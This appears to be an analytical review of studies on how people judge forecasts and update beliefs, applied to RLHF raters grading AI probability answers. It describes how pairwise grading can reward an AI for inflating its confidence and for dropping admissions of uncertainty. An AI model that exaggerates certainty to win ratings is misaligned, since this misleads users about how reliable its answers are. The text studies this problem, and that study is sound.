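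In fifteen studies, Jay Naborn and Jonathan Bogard found a similar focus on the named winner when forecasts also gave a margin. In one study, pundit A predicted that Smith would win an election by 9 points, and pundit B predicted that Jones would win by 1. Smith won by 3. Although pundit B was off by 4 points and pundit A by 6, people thought A's forecast was better. The preference weakened when winning mattered less, for example when the forecast was about the score at half-time. People seem to weigh both the winner and the margin, giving more weight to whichever matters more in the situation.

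Naborn and Bogard argue that judging forecasters on what matters most about an event can be a mistake, because it may not be the best evidence of their skill. In their simulated tournament, which used professional forecasts of American football games, forecasters chosen for having picked the winner were about 4% less likely to pick the next winner than those chosen for having predicted the margin of victory more accurately.

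Critics have objected to the word "mistake". One argument is that if people care who wins, it is sensible for them to grade forecasts by who won, and researchers who call this a bias are only reporting that people don't think like their model. The football simulation partly answers this, since it also measures success by the winner, but a difference of 4% is small. A more specific objection concerns an experiment in which an election depended on whether it rained. Participants gave a higher rating to the forecaster whose candidate won because it stayed dry, which Naborn and Bogard read as a reward for luck. One critic replied that participants never learned whether the forecasters had taken the weather into account. A forecaster who had judged the risk of rain well would deserve some credit. This objection weakens the election experiment but doesn't refute the basic preference for forecasters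 who favoured the winner.

### The value of an exact hit

People also care more about being exactly right than about being close. *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) reports 16 studies of single-number predictions. In one, participants saw how many spotted petals each of 35 flowers had. The average was 3.2, the median was 4 and the most common value was 5. When asked to predict the number for the next flower, 68% answered within half a petal of 5. Predicting 5 gives the best chance of being exactly right, while predicting 3.2 minimizes the average squared error. In a version where people chose among three models' predictions, 61% chose the model that predicted 5, 26% chose 4 and 13% chose 3.2.

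Dietvorst argues that people mind each extra unit of error less than the one before. When participants imagined predicting a flower, going from exactly right to one petal off lowered their happiness by 2.30 points on a nine-point scale, and no later step lowered it by more than 0.95. For a die roll, the first step lowered it by 5.25 points and no later step by more than 0.20. Confusion doesn't seem to explain this, because in a study with a two-peaked distribution, the share predicting near a peak rose from 33% among people who got none of three numeracy questions right to 70% among those who got all three. Less numerate people were more prone to Yeung's framing effect, so the two results probably have different causes.

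Dietvorst treats the taste for exact hits as a preference, not an error, and suggests that builders of forecasting models have misunderstood what their users want. In the journal publisher's announcement, INFORMS's *People Care More About Being Right Than Avoiding Mistakes, New Study Finds* (2026), he warns that people may trust and adopt models less if the models are built for goals other than their own. A reward model trained on choices that favour exact hits would learn to favour exact-sounding answers, whether raters made those choices from preference or from error.

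Judging forecasts by hit or miss sometimes favours the more cautious forecaster. In *The boundary effect*, Teigen, Løhre and Hohle asked people to judge range forecasts for floods and volcanic eruptions. Participants considered a forecast accurate if the result fell inside the range or on its edge, and paid little attention to its distance from the "most likely" value. When the same result fell outside a narrower range, they called the forecast incorrect. By that standard, an AI that writes "between 2 and 20 centimetres" will look right more often than one that writes "between 8 and 12". Graders who know the outcome may therefore reward vague ranges as well as overconfident percentages.

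### How accurate grading rewards overconfidence

The problems so far have come from raters who attend to the wrong thing, but a rater who makes no mistakes can still push an AI towards overconfidence. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%, and one answer gives 70% while another gives 100%. The rater knows the outcome, works out both Brier scores correctly, and picks the answer with the lower score, which is the 100% answer whenever the event happens.

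| | Event happens (70%) | Event does not happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer that says 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Answer that says 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Rater picks | 100% | 70% | 100% answer, 7 times in 10 |

As with the tram answers, the honest forecast has the better average score but loses most of the comparisons. The 100% answer wins 70% of them by 0.09 and loses 30% by 0.51, but the preference data record only which answer won. Under the Bradley–Terry formula with c = 1, a developer who trains on many such picks will fit a reward for the 100% answer that is ln(70/30), or about 0.85, higher than the reward for the honest forecast.

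A small exaggeration wins as often as a large one. An answer of 71% beats 70% whenever the event happens, just as 100% does. In the same way, 72% beats 71%, and so on up, so an AI trained only to win these comparisons gains nothing by stopping short of certainty. Picking a winner on each question removes the incentive to report honest probabilities that a proper scoring rule provides.

Grading in batches would restore much of it. If the rater adds up each AI's Brier scores over ten separate questions of this kind, the AI that always answers 100% scores better only if it misses at most once. That happens about 15% of the time, compared with 70% when the rater grades a single question.

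That works only if the rater adds up squared errors, which a rater with the preferences Dietvorst describes wouldn't do. The 70% answer is best for a 70% event when the penalty is the error squared, as in the Brier score. If the penalty is the error raised to the power 1.5, the best answer is about 84%. With a power of 1, the penalty is the plain distance, and the best answer is 100%, with an average penalty of 0.30 against 0.42 for the 70% answer. Any power below 1, which represents diminishing sensitivity, also makes 100% the best answer. Dietvorst studied predictions of quantities such as petals and departure times, so nobody has yet shown that people grade probabilities this way. If they do, larger batches will not help.

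All of this depends on the rater knowing what happened, as when raters grade forecasts about past events or look up the result. It disappears if the developer can keep the outcome from them. A separate preference for confident wording could still lead raters to favour the 100% answer when the outcome is unknown.

### Reading a test result, and reading it twice

Raters may also mishandle the evidence they use to form their own view before the outcome is known. The best recent test of this with professionals comes from *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026), in which 372 Danish primary care physicians read descriptions of patients who might have a urinary tract infection. The physicians estimated the probability of infection, saw a test result, and estimated it again. Some saw a result from a urine dipstick, which they use routinely, and others saw one from a hypothetical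 AI tool.

Both sources had the same stated accuracy. They detected 80% of infections and correctly cleared 60% of patients without one. A positive result therefore doubles the odds of infection, while a negative result divides them by three, so the negative result is stronger evidence. Here is what the fitted weights imply for a patient who starts at 50%:

| Result | Bayes' rule | Physicians with the dipstick | Physicians with the AI |
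|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| Negative | 25% | 23% | 35% |

Physicians revised their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes when they used the dipstick. With the AI, they revised them by the same amount in log-odds after a positive result as after a negative one, as if the two were equally informative. They also prescribed more antibiotics after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick, though the evidence for that difference is weaker (p = 0.09). About a third of the physicians in the AI group barely revised their beliefs, but excluding them did not remove the error.

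These were the same kind of doctors and they saw the same numbers, so a general inability to handle unequal evidence can't explain the difference. Huang and colleagues think training explains it. Danish doctors learn that this dipstick is good for ruling infection out, but they have no such rule for the AI. Preference raters have probably never learned one either, so they would have to work out for themselves that an AI's "unlikely" might deserve more weight than its "likely".

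This part of the study suggests that physicians gave weight to the wrong evidence, not that they over-reacted. On average, they moved their estimates 41% less after an AI result than after a dipstick result, which fits the view that people move too little. The case for over-reaction comes from the second stage, where every physician saw both an AI result and a dipstick result for the same patient, and the two always agreed. Huang and colleagues told half the physicians that the AI had already used the dipstick result, and reminded them on every decision screen. They told the other half that the two results were independent.

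Physicians in the two groups revised their estimates by almost exactly the same amount. Under Bayes' rule, the first group should have moved 7.3 percentage points less, but the data rule out a gap of more than about 3 points. Some doctors might have believed they could read a dipstick better than the AI, which would justify looking at it again, but the result held when the minority who said so were excluded. The double-counting also affected treatment in a set of low-risk cases, where physicians prescribed antibiotics almost twice as often when a positive dipstick accompanied a positive AI result that already included it.

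Whether double-counting moves people too far depends on their other errors. When the two results overlapped and were both positive, the fitted weights raise the estimate for a patient from 50% to about 76%, where Bayes' rule gives 71%. When both were negative, the weights lower it to 20%, close to the correct 18%, because the physicians' habit of underweighting negative results roughly cancelled the double-counting. Suppose a rater handled evidence the same way after reading a news report and then an AI answer based on it. If the report was favourable, the rater would wrongly prefer a forecast of 80% to one of 70%. If it was unfavourable, the rater's belief would be close to correct, and they would probably choose the right forecast.

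## The view that the direction of error depends on the strength of the evidence

Under-reaction and over-reaction may come from the same habit. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) argue that people revise their beliefs too much on weak evidence and too little on strong evidence because they can't tell exactly how strong the evidence is. They support this with data from online card games, a survey of basketball fans, and prices in betting and options markets. The rival accounts rest mostly on similar laboratory tasks. None of these studies had people grade AI answers.

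### Knowing which way to move but not how far

A rater who hears that a committee endorsed the tram line knows that the line is now more likely to pass. It is harder to judge how much more likely, since few people know that endorsements are six times as common among proposals that pass as among those that fail. A rater who knew only the direction of the evidence would raise their estimate by the same moderate amount after any favourable evidence, which is too much when the evidence is weak and too little when it is strong. Most people have some idea of the strength, but if they realise that their idea is rough, they will adjust it towards a moderate value and make smaller errors of the same kind.

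Augenblick and colleagues derive a formula from this. Suppose that the logarithm of S, the signal strength, follows a bell curve with variance v across all the evidence a person meets. The person expects a strength of M before looking closely, then forms an estimate, e, which is right on average but has an error of variance w on the log scale. Bayes' rule combines the expectation and the estimate as a weighted average of logarithms:

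log(perceived S) = (1 − β)·log M + β·(log e + w/2), where β = v/(v + w)

The w/2 corrects for a skew that comes from taking logarithms. The sensitivity, β, lies between 0 and 1, and it is lower when the estimate is noisier. Undoing the logarithms and averaging over the errors in e gives a power law:

average perceived S = k·S^β, where k = M^(1 − β)·exp(β²w/2)

Perceived and true strength match when k·S^β = S. Dividing both sides by S^β leaves k = S^(1 − β), so the switching point is

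S* = k^(1/(1 − β))

On average, people over-react to evidence weaker than S* and under-react to evidence stronger than S*. The model replaces Grether's fixed weight, b, with k·S^(β − 1), which falls as the evidence gets stronger.

The switch appears, with or without the bell curves, whenever estimates are right on average, stronger evidence tends to produce higher estimates, and people move only part of the way from their expectation to their estimate. The model can also describe limited attention. If a piece of evidence has several equally important parts and a person takes in only some of them, β is the fraction taken in.

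### One card from a large deck

Earlier experiments had little chance of finding over-reaction to weak evidence. Benjamin's review covers about 500 versions of the bag-of-chips task, and no version that gave people a single clue used one weaker than a 60–40 split.

In Study 1a, Augenblick and colleagues tested a much wider range of evidence strengths on 500 people recruited online. Participants saw how many spades and diamonds were in a green deck and a purple deck. One deck had more spades, and the other had the same proportions reversed. A computer chose a deck at random and drew one card, and participants used the card's suit to estimate the probability that it came from each deck. The decks held 337 or 1,665 cards, so that round numbers would not steer participants toward an answer. If 202 of the 337 cards in the green deck are spades and 135 are diamonds, a spade has a likelihood ratio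 of about 1.5, and the correct answer is 60% for green. The ratios ranged from 1.02 to about 20.

Nearly everyone moved in the right direction, and people moved further on stronger evidence, but the increase was too small. They treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two thirds as strong as they were. A dislike of answering "50%" can't explain the over-reaction to weak evidence, because when the two decks were identical, 96% of the answers were exactly 50%.

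The fitted values were k = 0.88 and β = 0.76, which put the switching point at S = 0.59, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. From a 50% prior, they imply:

| Likelihood ratio | True S | Average perceived S | Bayes' rule | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 54.5% | 56% |
| 1.8 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 64% | 64% |
| 6 | 1.79 | 1.37 | 86% | 80% |
| 9 | 2.20 | 1.60 | 90% | 83% |
| 19 | 2.94 | 2.00 | 95% | 88% |

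The last column is approximate because the model describes average perceived strength, and the probability at that average differs from the average of people's probabilities. Suppose half of a group perceives a strength of 0.6 and the other half 2.6. The average strength is 1.6, which corresponds to 83%, but the two halves believe 65% and 93%, which average 79%. The approximation is good when people's perceptions are close together.

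Study 1a used a 50% prior throughout, so base-rate neglect could not affect the answers. Study 1b repeated the task with 500 new participants, added priors of one third and one quarter, and found the same pattern. Participants neglected the base rate slightly, giving the prior a weight of 0.94, but accounting for this made little difference.

### Basketball games and market prices

Card games with odd-sized decks resemble a mathematics exam, so in Study 2 Augenblick and colleagues used basketball, which fans understand from experience. They asked 500 American fans to follow imaginary professional games, each starting with 2 minutes 40 seconds left in one of the four quarters. Participants learned one team's actual chance of winning from that position, then saw four possessions and revised the probability after each. A basket late in the game is much stronger evidence about the winner than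 the same basket early on. The researchers took the correct answers from an online calculator based on past games.

The fans treated events in the first quarter as about 1.6 times as strong as they were, and events in the fourth quarter as less than two thirds as strong. They switched from over-reaction to under-reaction around the third quarter.

| Task | k | β | Likelihood ratio at the switch |
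|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a, mirror-image decks | 0.88 | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| Study 1a, unequal decks | 0.84 | 0.56 | 2.0 |
| Study 1b, varied priors | 0.89 | 0.61 | 2.1 |
| Study 2, basketball | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.2 |

The same pattern appears with cards and basketball, but the estimates differ. With a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the card estimates from Study 1a imply that people over-react by about 9%, whereas the basketball estimates imply that they under-react by about a third. The theory is consistent with this difference, since the middling value should depend on what people are used to, but it doesn't predict that value. Predicting whether raters will over-react to a given argument would therefore require estimating k and β from rater data.

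In the card games, the effect was weaker among participants whose errors varied less from question to question, those who had already played more rounds, and those who did better on a short test of questions whose obvious answer is wrong. It was also weaker among people who said they followed the news more. These results fit the idea that a more precise estimate needs less shading. The effect also seemed weaker among participants who felt more certain of their answers, but that result just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

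Market prices offer a test with real money, but nobody knows the correct probability at each moment. Augenblick and colleagues therefore relied on a property of Bayes' rule. On average, the squared changes in a Bayesian's belief, p, must add up to the fall in uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p). If a betting price goes from 50% to 53% and back, the squared changes add up to 0.0018, but uncertainty hasn't fallen. If prices often move like this, the market is over-reacting.

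They applied the test to about 260,000 sporting events on the betting exchange Betfair. In all five sports, prices moved too much early in the game, when news is weak, and generally too little near the end. In basketball the switch came around the end of the third quarter, close to where the fans in Study 2 switched. Options on the S&P 500 share index showed the same pattern from 1996 to 2018, with too much movement until about ten trading days before the options expired.

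The pattern evidently persists among experienced traders with money at stake. But its cause is harder to identify from market data than from the experiments, because a price combines many people's beliefs with their reasons for trading, time remaining is only a proxy for the strength of news, and base-rate neglect can also produce excess movement.

### From a shaded belief to a choice between answers

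Suppose a rater starts at 50% and reads evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9. The correct forecast is 90%, but the rater's belief reaches only about 83%. If the rater prefers the answer closest to that belief, they will choose an answer of 80% over the correct 90%, because 83% is closer to 80%. This preference is an assumption, and there is no known test of it on preference raters.

Over-reaction to weak evidence causes smaller errors in a choice like this. With a likelihood ratio of 1.2, the correct forecast is 54.5%, and a rater whose own estimate is 56% would choose 57% over it. That mistake raises the expected Brier score by only 0.0006, compared with 0.01 for choosing 80% over 90%. If raters behave like the card players, their preferences will mainly penalise forecasts that are rightly far from 50%.

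The bias pulls raters towards the middle only when they start near 50%. As with a fixed discount, a rater who starts at 90% and reads strong evidence against the claim will stay too close to 90%, and so will favour the more extreme answer.

Hedged wording fits the theory well because words such as "probably" show a direction but leave the strength vague. Suppose that, from a particular AI, "probably" has a likelihood ratio of 2 and "almost certainly" has one of 19. A rater who adjusted these ratios as they would for cards would treat them as about 1.9 and 7.4. The rater would still find "almost certainly" more convincing, but would see much less difference between a cautious answer and a confident one.

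Unlike cards, however, AI answers raise the question of whether to trust the source. In Kovach and colleagues' face experiment, an "over 21" message had a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. For someone who started at 45%, Bayes' rule gives 69% and the Study 1a estimates give 66%, but participants averaged 53%. Shading alone explains only a small part of the shortfall.

### The size of a sample and the look of it

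Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky offered a different reconciliation in 1992. They distinguished the strength of evidence (how extreme it looks) from its weight (how much of it there is or how reliable it is). People attend mainly to strength, so they are overconfident when a small sample looks striking and underconfident when a large one looks mixed.

For example, suppose independent experts are each right 60% of the time about votes like the tram line's. If all three experts expect approval, the likelihood ratio is 1.5³, or about 3.4. If ten of seventeen expect approval, the ratio is the same, because three more experts expect approval than rejection. Both results should raise a 50% prior to 77%. Griffin and Tversky's account predicts that "all three experts" will persuade people more than "ten of seventeen". The power law predicts the same revision for both, because they have the same S.

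Both ideas can be true. In another part of Study 1a, Augenblick and colleagues showed people several cards and confirmed that people react less to several clues than to one clue of the same total strength. The reduction was about the same at every strength, which suggests that this error is separate from the one that depends on strength. It may also explain why Edwards's participants changed their estimates so little. For twelve chips with a combined ratio of 30, the single-card estimates predict about 90%, but people typically said 70% to 80%.

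When an AI supports a forecast with many weak reasons, a rater can over-react or under-react. Ten independent reasons with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 each should take a rater from 50% to 86%. A rater who over-reacts to each reason reaches 92%, while one who judges them as a single body of evidence reaches 80%, or less if they also give too little weight to the number of reasons. How the answer presents its reasons could therefore determine which error the rater makes.

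Augenblick and colleagues also found that when participants could buy up to three clues before answering, they bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones. A rater with the same habit might read several minor articles instead of one good source.

### When even the direction is unclear

Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber (2023) start from a similar idea they call cognitive uncertainty, which is people's doubt about whether they have worked out the right answer. In their model, this doubt makes people shift their answer back towards their prior belief, so on average they under-react. In Augenblick and colleagues' model, people instead shift towards the belief that evidence of middling strength would justify.

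The two accounts make similar predictions for strong evidence, but only the power law predicts overreaction to weak evidence. If a person starts from a 50% prior and moves the correct answer a quarter of the way back towards it, a likelihood ratio of 9 leads to 80%, close to the power law's 83%. A ratio of 1.2 leads to 53%, below the correct 54.5%, while the power law gives 56%. Enke and Graeber's experiment didn't include evidence that weak. The card results favour the power law, at least where people know which way the evidence points.

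People don't always know which way a piece of evidence points. If the council orders a second cost study, a rater may not be able to tell whether this is a good sign for the tram line. Augenblick and colleagues extend their model to such cases and find that people would lean towards leaving their estimates unchanged, much as Enke and Graeber predict. An AI's answer usually states which way a fact points, so a rater who accepts the AI's reading is in the same position as the card players. A rater who finds the fact without that help may under-react to it, or ignore it if it is very weak.

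### Inferring a state and forecasting from it

In *The inference-forecast gap in belief updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2026) found that people can make opposite errors with the same evidence, so the strength of the evidence can't be the whole explanation. In their main experiment, 279 online participants considered firms that were either good or bad. A good firm's monthly share-price growth averaged 100 and a bad firm's averaged 0, with random variation around both. After seeing one month's growth, participants gave the probability that the firm was good. In another part of the experiment, they saw the same figure and forecast the next month's growth.

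Both questions have the same numerical answer. Someone who is 73% sure that the firm is good should forecast 0.73 × 100 + 0.27 × 0 = 73. Participants' answers were far apart:

| Question | Answers that under-reacted | Answers that over-reacted | Average movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the firm good? | 61% | 24% | 14.6 |
| What will growth be next month? | 40% | 53% | 31.9 |
| Correct answer to either | – | – | 23.4 |

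The difference came largely from shortcuts. Suppose the firm is equally likely to be good or bad, growth varies with a standard deviation of 100, and this month's figure is 150. The correct answer to both questions is 73. When judging the firm, people most often stayed at their prior of 50, which they gave in 30% of answers. In 21% of forecasts, people answered 100, as if the firm were certainly good, and in 12% they repeated the latest figure of 150. These two shortcuts were rare when people judged the firm.

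Fan and colleagues think the gap arises because people answer with whichever number resembles the quantity they were asked for. Complexity doesn't seem to be the reason, because the gap remained even when participants could see their own probabilities while forecasting and could have typed the same number again. When the researchers described the firm's state as its long-run average profit, so that both questions asked for an amount of profit, the forecasting shortcuts also became common when participants judged the firm's state. Participants then over-reacted on average in that judgment too.

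The gap was larger with stronger evidence but appeared even with the weakest. On this point, Fan and colleagues' account differs from the power law, which assigns each piece of evidence a single strength and so predicts the same error for both questions. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Economists Examine How People Infer, Revise Beliefs in Face of New Information*, Fan argues that explaining people's errors requires knowing how they picture the problem.

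A rater who judges the tram forecasts is predicting an event, a task in which people tended to over-react, but the over-reaction was weaker when the forecasts were probabilities. In a version where share prices could only go up or down and participants gave the chance of each, they under-reacted on average in their forecasts, though less than in their judgments about the firm. When participants instead forecast the chance that a firm's revenue would rise, the gap between forecasts and judgments about the firm disappeared. Even in the main experiment, participants no longer over-reacted on average in their forecasts once Fan and colleagues excluded answers outside 0 to 100 and answers that moved the wrong way. Over-reaction is therefore a greater worry when raters compare forecasts of amounts, such as prices or passenger numbers, than when they compare percentages for yes-or-no questions.

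### Features that people neglect

In *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, Bastianello and Imas (2026) try to explain both sets of results with one mechanism. The strength of evidence often depends on several features, and people notice some more than others. When people neglect a feature, they substitute a value from experience. If they neglect only one, they over-react to weak evidence and under-react to strong evidence, which is the familiar pattern. If they neglect several to different degrees, that pattern may not hold.

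In Bastianello and Imas's experiment, some online participants judged whether a firm was good or bad, and others forecast its future profits. The researchers varied the size of a surprise in the firm's profits and its persistence, the share of the surprise that carries over into the next month. Apart from anything the surprise implies about the kind of firm, a forecaster should raise the forecast for next month's profits by the size of the surprise times its persistence.

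Forecasters acted as if persistence were a weighted average of its true value, with a weight of 0.4, and a default of 0.9, with a weight of 0.6. If the true persistence was 0.1, they would have acted as if it were 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.58. Leaving aside their smaller errors about the size of the surprise, a surprise of 1 should raise the forecast by 0.1 but raises it by 0.58, and a surprise of 2 should raise it by 0.2 but raises it by 1.16. The excess doubles from 0.48 to 0.96, so people over-react more to the stronger evidence, and there is no strength at which they switch to under-reacting.

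Participants who judged the firm had a lower default, 0.6, and gave true persistence no weight. They also said this question brought coin flips to mind, whereas forecasting made people think of company profits. That would help explain why Fan and colleagues found such different answers to two questions about the same firm.

Raters could make this mistake with an AI answer that cites a jump in public support for the tram line after a festival. The size of the jump is easy to notice, but raters may overlook how quickly such jumps fade. Those who do will be too impressed by any jump, especially a large one. Pointing out that jumps fade may help only partly. When Bastianello and Imas drew participants' attention to persistence, participants considered it more but became less sensitive to the size of the surprise.

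## The view that much of this is not error

On all three views, any departure from Bayes' rule is a mistake. Sceptics reply that researchers may be putting the wrong inputs into the rule. The experimenter knows how reliable the evidence is, but participants have to guess, and a cautious guess can look like a bias. The sceptics' evidence comes from a simulation, online experiments about hidden sticks and sports results, and people's scores for AI answers and for requests for AI help. Only the scores come from datasets built for RLHF, and they don't concern forecasts.

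### Distrusting the source

Someone who doubts a source should revise their beliefs less than someone who trusts it completely. Corner, Harris and Hahn (2010), in *Conservatism in Belief Revision and Participant Skepticism*, use this to explain the poker-chip results. In the classic studies, the experimenters told participants that the chips were drawn at random, but often chose a colour by touch. A wary participant might therefore treat each chip as a possibly false report of a random draw.

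Let h be the chance that the source reports evidence that exists, and f the chance that it reports evidence that doesn't. Then

P(report | claim true) = h·P(evidence | claim true) + f·P(no evidence | claim true)

The same formula applies when the claim is false, and the ratio of the two results is the likelihood ratio of the report. Corner and colleagues simulated a participant who assumes h = 0.6 and f = 0.4. If the bags are 70% and 30% red, the likelihood ratio of a red chip falls from 2.33 to 0.54/0.46, or 1.17. The log likelihood ratio falls to 19% of its original value, compared with 20% when the bags are 60% and 40% red. The simulation reproduces Phillips and Edwards's findings that people under-reacted more when each chip was more informative, and by about the same proportion however many chips they saw.

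The first match is only in direction, since 19% and 20% are almost the same. The explanation also requires a lot of distrust. To give Edwards's typical answers of 70% to 80%, a participant would have to think that the reported color of each chip had a 29% to 37% chance of being wrong, when a 50% chance would make the chips worthless as evidence. Corner and colleagues call for a direct test, such as letting participants draw the chips themselves.

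Distrust is more plausible when the source is an AI that might invent a fact. Suppose committees endorse 60% of the tram proposals that pass and 10% of those that fail, which gives the likelihood ratio of 6 used earlier. A rater thinks the AI has an 80% chance of reporting an endorsement if there was one and a 20% chance of making one up if there wasn't. The likelihood ratio of the AI's report is then 0.56/0.26, or about 2.2, and the rater should raise their estimate from 20% to only 35%. Offered forecasts of 30% and 70%, this rater will sensibly pick 30%. If the endorsement was real, the preference data still favour the worse forecast, which is a problem for the developer whether or not the rater made a mistake.

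### When Bayes' rule gives no single answer

When an adviser's reliability is unknown, the correct belief depends on what people assume about that reliability. Kovach and colleagues point out that even published accuracy figures don't determine the correct belief when the person and the AI have looked at the same thing. In their face experiment, the AI gave the message "over 21" for 83% of the people over 21 and 30% of those under 21. But a participant who has already studied a photograph needs the AI's rates for faces like that one.

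For a participant at 45%, the overall rates imply a new belief of 69% if the AI's errors are unrelated to the participant's impression. Suppose instead that, among faces that look 45% likely to be over 21, the AI gives the "over 21" message for 60% of those who are and 50% of those who aren't. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.2, and the correct belief is about 50%. Both cases are consistent with the same overall rates.

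Kovach and colleagues show that a Bayesian model without the independence assumption can fit almost any response from people who start somewhere between 0% and 100%. A good fit is therefore little evidence for this argument that participants were reasoning correctly. The model does require anyone at exactly 0% or 100% to stay there. The data conflict with that requirement, but a person who moves a slider to 0% may only mean "very unlikely". To defend preference raters with this argument, a researcher would have to ask them how often they think the AI is right about questions like the one in front of them.

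### What a weak argument reveals

Weak evidence for a claim can be a good reason to believe it less when it comes from someone trying to persuade you. A prosecutor who calls one witness with circumstantial evidence, for example, has probably found nothing stronger. In *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* (2022), Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins model a listener who reasons this way about a speaker trying to persuade them.

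The listener first works out how convincing each true piece of evidence would be at face value. The chance that the speaker presents a given piece is then proportional to

(face-value belief in the speaker's conclusion)^g

where g measures how strongly the listener expects the speaker to argue for one side. If g is 0, the speaker picks evidence at random. If g is very large, the speaker always picks the strongest piece. The best-fitting value in their experiment was 2.26, at which a speaker is 2.3 times as likely to present evidence worth 80% as evidence worth 55%. Finally, the listener applies Bayes' rule to the speaker's choice.

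Suppose an AI forecasts that the tram line will pass, and the only reason it gives is a friendly editorial in the local paper. Assume that editorials and committee endorsements are independent once we know whether a proposal passes:

| | Proposals that pass | Proposals that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Committee endorsement | 60% | 10% |
| Friendly editorial | 50% | 40% |
| Friendly editorial but no endorsement | 20% | 36% |

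If the AI mentions editorials regardless of what else it knows, the likelihood ratio is 50/40, and a rater who starts at 20% should rise to 24%. If the AI always gives its best reason, it cites an editorial only when there is no endorsement. The likelihood ratio is then 20/36, and the rater should fall to 12%. A rater who first thought these two kinds of AI equally likely should end at about 19%.

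Barnett and colleagues tested the idea with 723 online participants. Five hidden sticks were each between one and nine inches long. One contestant earned a reward if the participant judged the sticks' average length to be above five inches, and the other earned one if the participant judged it to be below. Each contestant could reveal one stick. Before judging, participants looked at an example set and said which stick each contestant would show first.

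About two thirds of participants expected contestants to show their strongest stick. When these participants saw weak evidence, such as a six-inch stick from the contestant arguing for "long", their average belief in that contestant's side was 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral. The other participants averaged 50.1, so the weak evidence neither persuaded them nor backfired.

The link with expectations supports the sceptics, because a simple misreading of the stick would not depend on what participants thought of the contestant. But Barnett and colleagues measured those expectations rather than assigning them, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as effort. Asking about the contestants first may also have prompted some of the reasoning. A rival model, in which people count any evidence below a minimum strength as evidence against the claim, fitted only slightly worse.

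Hedges can work in the same way. The careful AI in an earlier example wrote "almost certainly" for 60% of true claims and 10% of false ones. If it writes "probably" for 30% of true claims and 40% of false ones, then "probably" has a likelihood ratio of 0.75 and should lower a rater's belief from 20% to 16%. *"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain"* (2024) reports a related result for stronger wording. Across nine studies, people often trusted statements marked as certain less than plain ones.

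This argument does not justify choosing an overconfident answer. A rater who takes "about 70%" as a sign that the AI has no better evidence should lower their estimate of the chance of approval, which moves it even further from 95%. The argument can explain why a hedged answer fails to convince a rater, but not why the rater would then reward one that says "almost certainly".

### Uncertain advice and unsure advisers

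Raters may object to how a hedge sounds and not to the uncertainty it expresses. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, separated the two in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. In most of these, people predicted basketball or baseball results with advice based on betting odds. Some advisers sounded confident and others began with "I am not sure, but". Whether the advice itself was certain or uncertain varied independently. Participants rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the adviser seemed, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020).

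An economist's blog post, *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), quotes the results for individual wordings:

| Wording | Rating compared with a plain "The Cubs will win" |
|---|---|
| "I am not sure, but …" | Lower |
| "The Cubs will probably win" | Lower |
| "The Cubs are more likely to win" | No lower |
| "I am X% confident that …" | About the same |
| "There is a 57% chance that the Cubs will win" | Higher |

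In the last two studies, participants chose between two advisers, which is closer to what preference raters do. When one adviser gave an unqualified prediction and the other gave an approximate percentage, more than four in five participants chose the adviser who gave the percentage, regardless of the order.

These results are evidence against a general dislike of uncertainty. They don't quite show that people dislike vagueness, because "more likely" is about as vague as "probably" and only "probably" lowered the ratings. Perhaps "probably", like "I am not sure", suggests that the adviser has doubts. It could be reasonable to rate an adviser lower for that, since one who admits to being unsure may know less. Participants couldn't have known that the advice in these studies was equally good either way.

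Later work used advice from a statistical model, which is a closer match for an AI. In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) ran 12 studies with 17,615 participants, who usually made a prediction and then chose whether to submit their own figure or the model's for a bonus. Some saw only a best guess, such as 45 total points in a football game. Others were also told there was a 75% chance that the total would fall between 30 and 60. In every study but one, people who saw the range followed the advice at least slightly more often, though not every difference was statistically significant. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that a range may show some people that their own guess is unreasonable.

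Sports fans know that games are unpredictable, so they have reason to doubt anyone who says with certainty that a 57% favourite will win. A rater may not know how predictable a council vote is. Gaertig and Simmons also cite earlier experiments in which people preferred overconfident advisers to well-calibrated ones, at least when they couldn't easily check who had been right. Raters who grade forecasts about open questions can't easily check this either.

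If the sports results carry over, raters will probably prefer "about 70%" to "almost certainly", and mark down answers like "I'm not sure, but it will probably pass". An AI trained on their choices would learn the useful habit of giving numbers, but it would also learn to stop admitting when it is unsure.

### Ratings with no belief behind them

Each argument so far assumes that the rater holds some belief about the answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, arguing that raters often give a score because the task requires one. Some raters have no view, and their scores express what survey researchers call non-attitudes. Others construct a preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, so their scores can change with the wording or the day.

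One rater in the PRISM dataset scored the same AI greeting, a reply to "Hello", at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and then as evasive. Ghafouri and colleagues examined only inconsistent ratings, taking 44 repeated items on which a rater's scores differed by at least 15 points. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes and 14 to be constructed preferences. Their estimates of how often PRISM raters contradict themselves on similar items range from 20% to 55%, depending on which pairs they count.

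Their most striking result comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored how harmful it would be for an AI to help with various requests. Removing the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of the requests. The more consistent half also gave scores about 13 points higher on average, so averaging across raters would not fully remove the effect of inconsistency.

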